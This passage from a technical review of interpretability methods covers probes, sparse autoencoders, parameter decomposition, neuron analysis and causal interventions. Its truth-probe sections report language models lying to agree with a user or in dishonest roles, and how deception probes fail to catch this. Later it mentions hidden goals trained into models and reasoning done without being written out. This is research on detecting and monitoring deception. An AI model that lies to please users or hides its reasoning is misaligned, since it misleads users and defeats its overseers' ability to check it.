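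Suppose the same type of probe reads 160 labels of two kinds from two different networks. The table gives the probability each probe assigns to the correct labels in each block, and the resulting code length.

| Labels | Probe A: probability | Probe A: bits | Probe B: probability | Probe B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
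| 41–80 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 12.9 |
| 81–160 | 0.95 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 5.9 |
| Total | | 23.6 | | 53.5 |

Both probes predict the last 80 labels with 100% accuracy and equal confidence. Probe B's code is more than twice as long because Probe B needed more examples to learn the pattern.

The same thing happened with ELMo's word vectors, which the model produces before it processes context. An MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

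They also measured code length in an untrained-network control, which runs the same analysis on a network with random weights. Their version kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized everything above them. For part-of-speech tags, a probe was 97.8% accurate on the trained network and 95.7% on the randomized one. It reached only 91.3% on the word vectors alone, so even random layers helped, presumably by mixing in information from neighbouring words. The code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained network, 294 for the randomized one and 462 for the word vectors. A probe's high accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that training contributed anything to the layers that process context.

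### Maps of space and time

In the best-known probing study of large language models, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes on the activations to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest, 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 on places the probe had not seen. It was 0.84 for probes predicting the year in which historical figures died. MLP probes did hardly any better, so the information is available in linear form.

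Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe might learn the map from its training labels instead of reading it from the model's activations. If a model stores only which country each place is in, for example, the probe can learn where each country is and predict the country's centre for every place in it. To test for this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. This error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as weak evidence that the model itself contains a map.

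Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis in *World Properties without World Models*, using static word vectors as a stricter baseline. These vectors summarize which words appear near each other in a body of text, and no network processes the names. Some represent single words, and others represent specific entities on Wikipedia.

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
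|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Llama is the most precise, but much of its R² comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation gave worse predictions than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. The entity vectors have an advantage because each one is already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name.

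These results weaken the case for a map but don't refute it. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear model could predict from the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why maps should appear in both kinds of representation. How often two place names or two words for times occur together depends mostly on how far apart the places or times are. A model that captures these frequencies represents places on a curved sheet, historical time as an open curve and cyclic time as a circle. The map can then be a compact summary of the text, but decoding it is poor evidence that the model does anything more with geography than associate words.

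### Counting on a curve

A linear probe can also make a representation look simpler than it is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores it along one direction.

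But when the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A single number, the count, still gives a position on the curve, but the curve itself bends through several dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would not be enough to represent the counts. First, if 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Second, the model has to compare the count with the width of the line of text. Attention heads compare vectors by multiplying them. On a ray, the product keeps growing with the count, but on a curve, a head can rotate the counts so that the product peaks shortly before the line is full. Changing the activations within the six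 dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

### Truth probes under changed conditions

Truth is the most useful test case for robust generalization, because researchers have trained many probes for it and tested them under very different conditions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies from 2023 found that language models separate true from false statements along a direction in their activations, and that some of the probes worked across topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes could fail on sentences containing "not".

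Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this failure depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same ranking. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms. Probes could detect truth about arithmetic only in later layers, so a test at a single layer can miss it.

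*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes in three models generally did not transfer from one task to another.

Even perfect transfer can be misleading if the conditions share an irrelevant feature. In *Rift* (2026), lie probes trained on one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the other two. But all the lies came from prompts proposing a fiction game, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. As *Rift* acknowledges, the probes may have learned to recognize the type of prompt.

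von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed that clue. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an assistant. In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the character. In the second, true and false answers both follow the character's prompt. A third test uses questions where only the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction. The table gives AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

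| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Wrong answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
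| Facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes come from earlier work. Their scores in the last column are far below chance, which suggests that they partly measure whether the model is following instructions. In most of their training data, telling the truth and following instructions went together. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this correlation from the last probe's training data, so its perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising. Its result on the characters is more informative because its training data didn't include them.

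Probe performance depends heavily on the surrounding text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

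### What a failed transfer means

When a probe fails on new data, the model may lack a shared representation, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. Suppose that in topic A, the activations for true statements lie at (1, 3) and those for false ones at (−1, −3), while in topic B they lie at (1, −3) and (−1, 3). A difference-of-means probe trained on A has weights (2, 6). It scores B's true statements −16 and its false ones 16, which is the wrong order. But the first coordinate alone separates true from false statements in both topics, and a probe trained on both has weights (2, 0) and makes no mistakes.

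Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. Nearly all of these probes failed, with AUROC around 0.55, when the model lied to agree with a user or when the user had asked it to play a dishonest person. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one.

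The team could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction a with the direction b of a probe trained on the new data. They used

similarity = aᵀΣb / √( aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations, which gives more weight to directions along which they vary a lot. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine between the directions accounted for 56%.

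Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality. The jointly trained probe shows that a single direction can serve all the datasets. It is weaker evidence that the model itself has a general concept of truth, because the probe saw examples of every kind and may have combined several narrow directions into one. A better test would be to leave one kind of lie out of the training data and then test the probe on it. The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues passed a similar test with the characters. It is as simple as the earlier probes, so their failures on the characters were due at least partly to their training data. The model's own training matters too. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached an AUROC of 0.74 on lies told to please a user in the base version of a 70-billion-weight Llama, but 0.62 in the chat version.

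### Compactness without evidence of use

A successful linear probe shows that a linear function can read a property from the activations, and a short online code shows that the probe can learn to do this from few examples. If probes on an untrained network do much worse, these results are good evidence that training arranged the activations around that property. But the code describes only the labels given the activations, not the network that produced the activations. For example, if a network looked up sums modulo 97 in a table and wrote each answer along a separate direction, a probe would still learn to read the answers from a few examples of each.

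Probing also cannot show that a network uses a concept, because it never changes the network. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a smaller Llama model's activations along the researchers' general truth direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while pushing them along most of the narrower directions made it better.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", and it answered 36.3% correctly. Probes trained on ordinary addition showed that the model places the numbers in these questions on imperfect circles. The team fine-tuned the model to make the circles more regular, without any feedback on its answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. But accuracy rose only to 37.3% when they copied just the improved circles into the original model. Copying the 16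 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement.

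## Decomposition: finding a network's parts without choosing them in advance

Probing can only find a concept that a researcher has thought to look for. Decomposition methods first split a network's activations or weights into parts, and researchers then work out what each part represents. If a model contains a compact theory that nobody has guessed, some of those parts might be pieces of it. But a vector or matrix can be split in endless ways, and a method that returned tidy parts for every network would be poor evidence about any particular network.

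### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them partly overlapping directions.

Two neurons, for example, have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the features exactly. When the first two are active together at strength 1, the readings are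 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network registers both at half strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them, so the third feature adds little error overall.

Larger spaces have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial features and found that the networks packed the features together in this way when the features were rarely active.

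### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the packing. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard design,

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b and c are vectors of constants. The vector z has one number for each of the D entries in the dictionary, and D is usually many times larger than the number of dimensions of x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active entries in the proportions given by z. Training minimizes

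‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of the numbers in z, which drives most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making z tiny and the columns very long. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in z.

Researchers usually call every dictionary entry a feature and name it after the texts that activate it most. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to predict a concept and to affect the model's behaviour. Training an autoencoder doesn't ensure that an entry does either. It finds directions that help to reconstruct activations from only a few entries at a time, and the network itself may not use those directions as units.

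### Why sparsity alone favours larger dictionaries

Researchers often compare autoencoders by L0, the average number of active entries per token, and prefer the lower number when the error is the same. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, show that this favors larger dictionaries, which have room for more specialized entries and so need fewer of them active at once. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every activation vector in the data gives an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but the autoencoder is then a lookup table, much like the table of sums modulo 97.

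Their alternative treats the autoencoder as a two-part code. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then states for each token which entries are active and how strongly. If a strength takes B bits and the name of an entry takes log₂ D bits, the cost per token is at most about

L0 · (B + log₂ D).

Suppose three autoencoders have the same reconstruction error, and a strength takes 7 bits.

| Entries in the dictionary | Active entries per token | Bits per active entry | Bits per token |
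|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 16,384 | 60 | 21 | 1,260 |
| 1,048,576 | 50 | 27 | 1,350 |

Description length selects the dictionary with 16,384 entries, whereas sparsity alone would select the one with a million. For the largest dictionary to have a shorter description length, it would have to use fewer than 47 active entries per token, because identifying each active entry takes more bits in a larger dictionary.

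For an openly available autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 25,000 entries and 65 active per token, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token. This appears to be a mistake, because they multiply the 1,999 bits needed to identify an entry by the 7 bits for its strength, while the formula adds them to give 2,006. The autoencoder's code is still shorter, even before counting the bits needed to send the impossibly large dictionary of sequences.

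The comparison with raw activations is less impressive than it looks, because the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of their variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that the comparison is slightly unfair. According to rate-distortion theory, which deals with codes that allow errors, an ideal code that also loses 7% of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, for each of the 768 numbers, even without a dictionary. That is about 1,470 bits per token. Both this figure and the autoencoder's 1,405 bits are upper limits, so the small difference between them is not evidence that the dictionary has captured much structure.

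A short code can still be hard for a person to interpret. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active entries is the sum of their separate explanations. Without this condition, a person would have to study combinations of entries, and 25,000 entries form more than 300 million pairs.

One test of the approach compared autoencoders with the same error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones learned entries that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest code came from a dictionary between these extremes, with entries for strokes that several digits share. One would hope for such shared parts in a compact description, but strokes in images are much easier to recognize than the parts of a language model.

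Minimizing description length also limits feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one entry with many narrower ones. One autoencoder had dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts. If concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, an autoencoder can have one entry for each, or three entries for "only A", "only B" and "both".

| Inputs containing both | Dictionary | Average active entries | Bits per input |
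|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | only A, only B, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | only A, only B, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The three-entry version is always sparser, but its code is shorter only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate entry for the pair.

### Whether the entries are the network's own units

If a language model computed with the entries in a dictionary, different autoencoders should find roughly the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace similar entries already there, but others improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionaries had missed. The team then trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found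 that the entries of large dictionaries were not basic units. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Autoencoders of the same size also learn different entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Those with about 131,000 entries, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries.

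*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used networks with random weights as a control and found that their entries got interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. This is probably because random layers still preserve the identity of each word, so an entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe. A high score can therefore reflect the text that went into the network rather than anything the network learned.

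The reconstruction also leaves out some of the information the model uses. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a whole circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which can make predictions even worse. These drops in performance look small on the usual scale because a model can predict most easy tokens without the features that matter for harder ones.

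The most relevant evidence on robust generalization comes from classifiers built on dictionary entries. If these entries matched the model's concepts, a classifier that used a few of them should be less likely to pick up shortcuts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared such classifiers with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, under conditions that included scarce data, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. The autoencoder-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had predicted that sparse, readable probes would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that they mostly did not.

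### Replies and newer autoencoders

Some of these problems depend on how one builds the autoencoder. In a position paper on feature consistency, Xiangchen Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that the right architecture can greatly improve agreement between runs. With autoencoders that keep only the k largest entries, the matched directions from separate runs on language-model activations had an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical. Agreement between runs rules out pure accident, but two runs of the same method can share that method's biases.

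Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) address splitting in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They train a series of nested dictionaries together and require each one to reconstruct the activations using only its own entries. General concepts then have to stay in the small inner dictionaries, and the outer ones can add detail. This reduces unwanted splitting but makes reconstruction slightly worse. Ayonrinde and colleagues had suggested a similar hierarchy because it can shorten the code. If the entry for "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, the code can leave out "bird" whenever "animal" is inactive.

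A different reply is that autoencoders are better for discovery than for classification. Google DeepMind's team lists several things that autoencoders helped to uncover, including representations of whether a model can recall facts about a person or place, a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and planning that did not appear in a model's output. Once researchers know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it and using simpler methods. These examples are good evidence that autoencoders are useful, but an entry can help researchers find a phenomenon without being a unit of the model's computation.

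Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes an autoencoder that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, a second copy (the decoder) turns the words back into an activation, and the two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions became more informative during training and helped in audits of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But a short description doesn't mean that the activation was simple, because the decoder is a large language model and can supply a great deal that the text leaves out.

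### Splitting the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, and a dictionary of activations leaves out the steps that produced them. Parameter decomposition tries to find those steps by splitting the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components P₁, …, P_C that add up to the network's weights θ:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

This makes the split faithful to the network. The network should also give almost the same output on any one input when it runs on only a few of the components. Each component should be simple, meaning it reads and writes few directions. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that stored features in superposition, but it required a lot of compute and was very sensitive to its settings.

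*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the approach more practical. It splits every weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A small extra network estimates each piece's importance for the current input as a number g from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the output. A separate penalty pushes the importances down, but a piece's importance can reach zero only if removing the piece or weakening it by any amount leaves the output unchanged.

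The pieces of a decomposition have to carry out the network's own computation. This is a much harder test than reconstructing activations, and it makes it more difficult for a method to invent units that the network doesn't use. The evidence is still mostly from small networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended the method to transformers and recovered the two-step circuit for continuing a repeated sequence from a toy model. It also found pieces of GPT-2 small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball, but these few pieces are far from accounting for everything the model does.

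### Training transformers with sparse weights

One can also train a network to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangling it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then removed as much of the network as they could without losing its ability to do a particular task. The remaining circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with similar loss.

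One task was to end quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons in the first layer together produce one signal for any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This short procedure is close to what a compact internal theory should look like, and the researchers checked it by deleting the rest of the network.

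Another circuit shows that a compact mechanism may not generalize robustly. To decide how many brackets should close a nested list, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized from the circuit that a longer list would dilute the average, and they used this to make the model give wrong answers. They could not have predicted this failure from a good score on the task. The circuit was small, readable and responsible for the behaviour, but its rule works only for lists of moderate length.

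Sparsity makes models less capable for a given size. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model is also a new model, so it may solve a task differently from the dense models people use. The team has only preliminary results on linking sparse models to dense ones.

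### The claim that neurons are already readable

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenges the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped to collect. The circuit that introduced the idea seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. Cammarata points out that no later part of the network reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. He also retrained the image model, InceptionV1, with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained model. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, whereas superposition would predict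 neurons that mix unrelated things.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. He calls the audit preliminary and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single function. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later in training also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Cammarata sees this as one concept branching out, but someone else might count two or three concepts.

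In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, more systematically. For each input, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested what the descriptions could be used for.

Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, substituting these simulated values undid 73% of the damage that the researchers could have undone. The second model could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

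The simulation result is the strongest, because the description has to work inside the model. The 95% figure comes from an easier test, since even an imprecise description of a neuron that responds to Colorado can be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. A 2.9% rise in loss is also larger than it sounds. On OpenAI's scale, it would raise a base model's loss of 0.90 by 0.026, which is more than the company's improvement in a typical year before February 2026. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it involves a different model and different text.

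inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each one needed to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons per token grew from about 14,000 to 286,000, and it also rose with size in the other three dense families. The headline figure for Goodfire's model also leaves out a "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. With its neurons included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A ranking of all neurons together brings this down to 12%.

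These results fit the view that single neurons are easy to describe but the whole computation takes a long description. A structure that needs 286,000 parts for one token may be readable part by part, but it is hard to call compact unless those parts follow a simpler pattern, which nobody has shown.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used, since an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters suggests harder material, such as patterns a model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The post has no results on any of these, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions would fail.

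inneratom-ai provides a small test of a related point. Neurons in the experts look especially selective on the tokens that the model sends to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, they looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method grouped the tokens instead. Much of their neatness there therefore came from the sorting of the text. The same may not hold for Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has less influence on which expert receives it.

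Independent work supports a more modest version of Goodfire's claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" for both. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts. This is another case in which a representation was easy to describe but not compact.

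Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Like autoencoders, the neuron basis is interpretable but did not beat a simple probe at classification.

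### Two laboratories change their priorities

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved effort away from complete decomposition. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, after being disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. Its announcement mentions superposition across layers and the errors of learned dictionaries, which showed "no signs of going away". Another obstacle was self-repair, in which other parts of a network can compensate for one that researchers have disabled, making the result hard to interpret. Models also now use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, so there is far more computation to explain.

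The team also regretted spending much of 2024 measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. Nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what an autoencoder that reached that level would be useful for. The team now prefers to test methods on concrete tasks, such as finding a goal hidden in a model, but still considers complete reverse-engineering one of several approaches that might work.

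Anthropic announced its own shift in December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate actual misbehaviour by Claude and other systems, and a worry that models' written reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

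These reasons are mostly about urgency, which is not evidence that a complete decomposition is impossible. Google DeepMind's reasons are more relevant to the scientific question because they include specific failures. Neither decision shows whether large models contain compact theories, but both reduce the effort going into the methods most likely to find them.

### What a decomposition has to show

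Suppose one network stores all 9,409 answers for addition modulo 97 in separate rows of weights, and another uses the circle algorithm with five frequencies. The first splits perfectly into rows that add up to the whole network. Each input needs only one row, and a single sentence can describe each row. The second splits into about ten directions, all of which are active on every input. If we count the parts used on each input, the lookup table looks ten times simpler than the circle algorithm. The circle algorithm has far fewer parts in total, though, because it uses the same ten or so directions for all 9,409 inputs instead of a separate row for each.

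The description length of a decomposition therefore has to count the full list of parts, which parts act on each input, how they combine, and whatever they fail to reproduce. That total should be well below the length of a plain code with the same error. The remaining error also has to have little effect on what the model can do. Bushnaq's conversion of the error to training compute measures that effect better than a percentage of the loss does.

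A decomposition must depend on what the network learned, so an untrained network should give a clearly worse one. A new random seed or a different dictionary size should give the same parts, or parts that researchers can translate into one another. Removing or changing a part should alter the output as its description predicts, on kinds of text not used to write the description. Researchers must also explain how the parts work together, because even good descriptions of 286,000 neurons don't explain what the model does with them.

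No method has met all these requirements for a full-sized language model. Parameter decomposition has the most demanding test of faithfulness but has worked mainly on small networks. Weight-sparse transformers, which are built to be easier to interpret, offer the clearest complete circuits, but for simple tasks. In large models, researchers have found many readable parts by using autoencoders and studying neurons. They can test whether a model relies on any of these parts by changing them and checking how the model's answers change.

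## Interventions: testing whether the model uses the structure

If changing part of a network changes its answer, this shows that the part matters, but not what it does. To test a hypothesis about its role, researchers write a simple algorithm that might describe the network, with variables for the intermediate results. They change a variable in the algorithm, change the matching activations in the network, and compare the two answers. If the answers agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Causal Abstraction* as a common language for separately developed methods, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering.

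To count as a compact theory, the algorithm must both agree with the network it describes and be much simpler than it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

### Swapping one variable in a sum

Suppose a network always adds three numbers, a, b and c, correctly. One algorithm computes a + b and then adds c. Another adds b and c first. Both always give the correct sum, so the network's ordinary answers can't show which of them it uses, if either.

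An interchange intervention can distinguish them by combining two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the base is 1 + 2 + 3, the source is 4 + 6 + 5, and a certain group of neurons holds S.

1. Run the algorithm on the source. This gives S = 10.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set S to 10. The answer is 10 + 3 = 13, which neither input would normally produce.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
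4. Run the network on the base, replace those neurons' activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue as usual.

If the neurons hold S and the later layers use it, the network should also answer 13. Other answers point to other explanations.

| What the later layers get from the swapped neurons | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing they use | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 10 |
| b + c | 12 |
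| a + b | 13 |
| The whole sum | 15 |

An answer of 13 doesn't show whether the neurons hold the sum of a and b or the two numbers separately. Researchers can check this by looking for a part of the group that carries only a. If swapping that part gives an answer of 9, the network stores a separately from b and adds them in a later layer.

One pair of inputs proves little, so researchers repeat the test on many. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

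interchange accuracy = (pairs with the same answer after the swap) / (all pairs tested).

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline, because guessing matches the algorithm's yes-or-no answers about half the time, and swaps between inputs with the same value of S can't change those answers. Li and Webb's role swaps in small transformers used the same approach, but with average activations instead of activations from a single source.

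### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also encodes other information. Swapping whole neurons can then fail even though the network follows the algorithm exactly.

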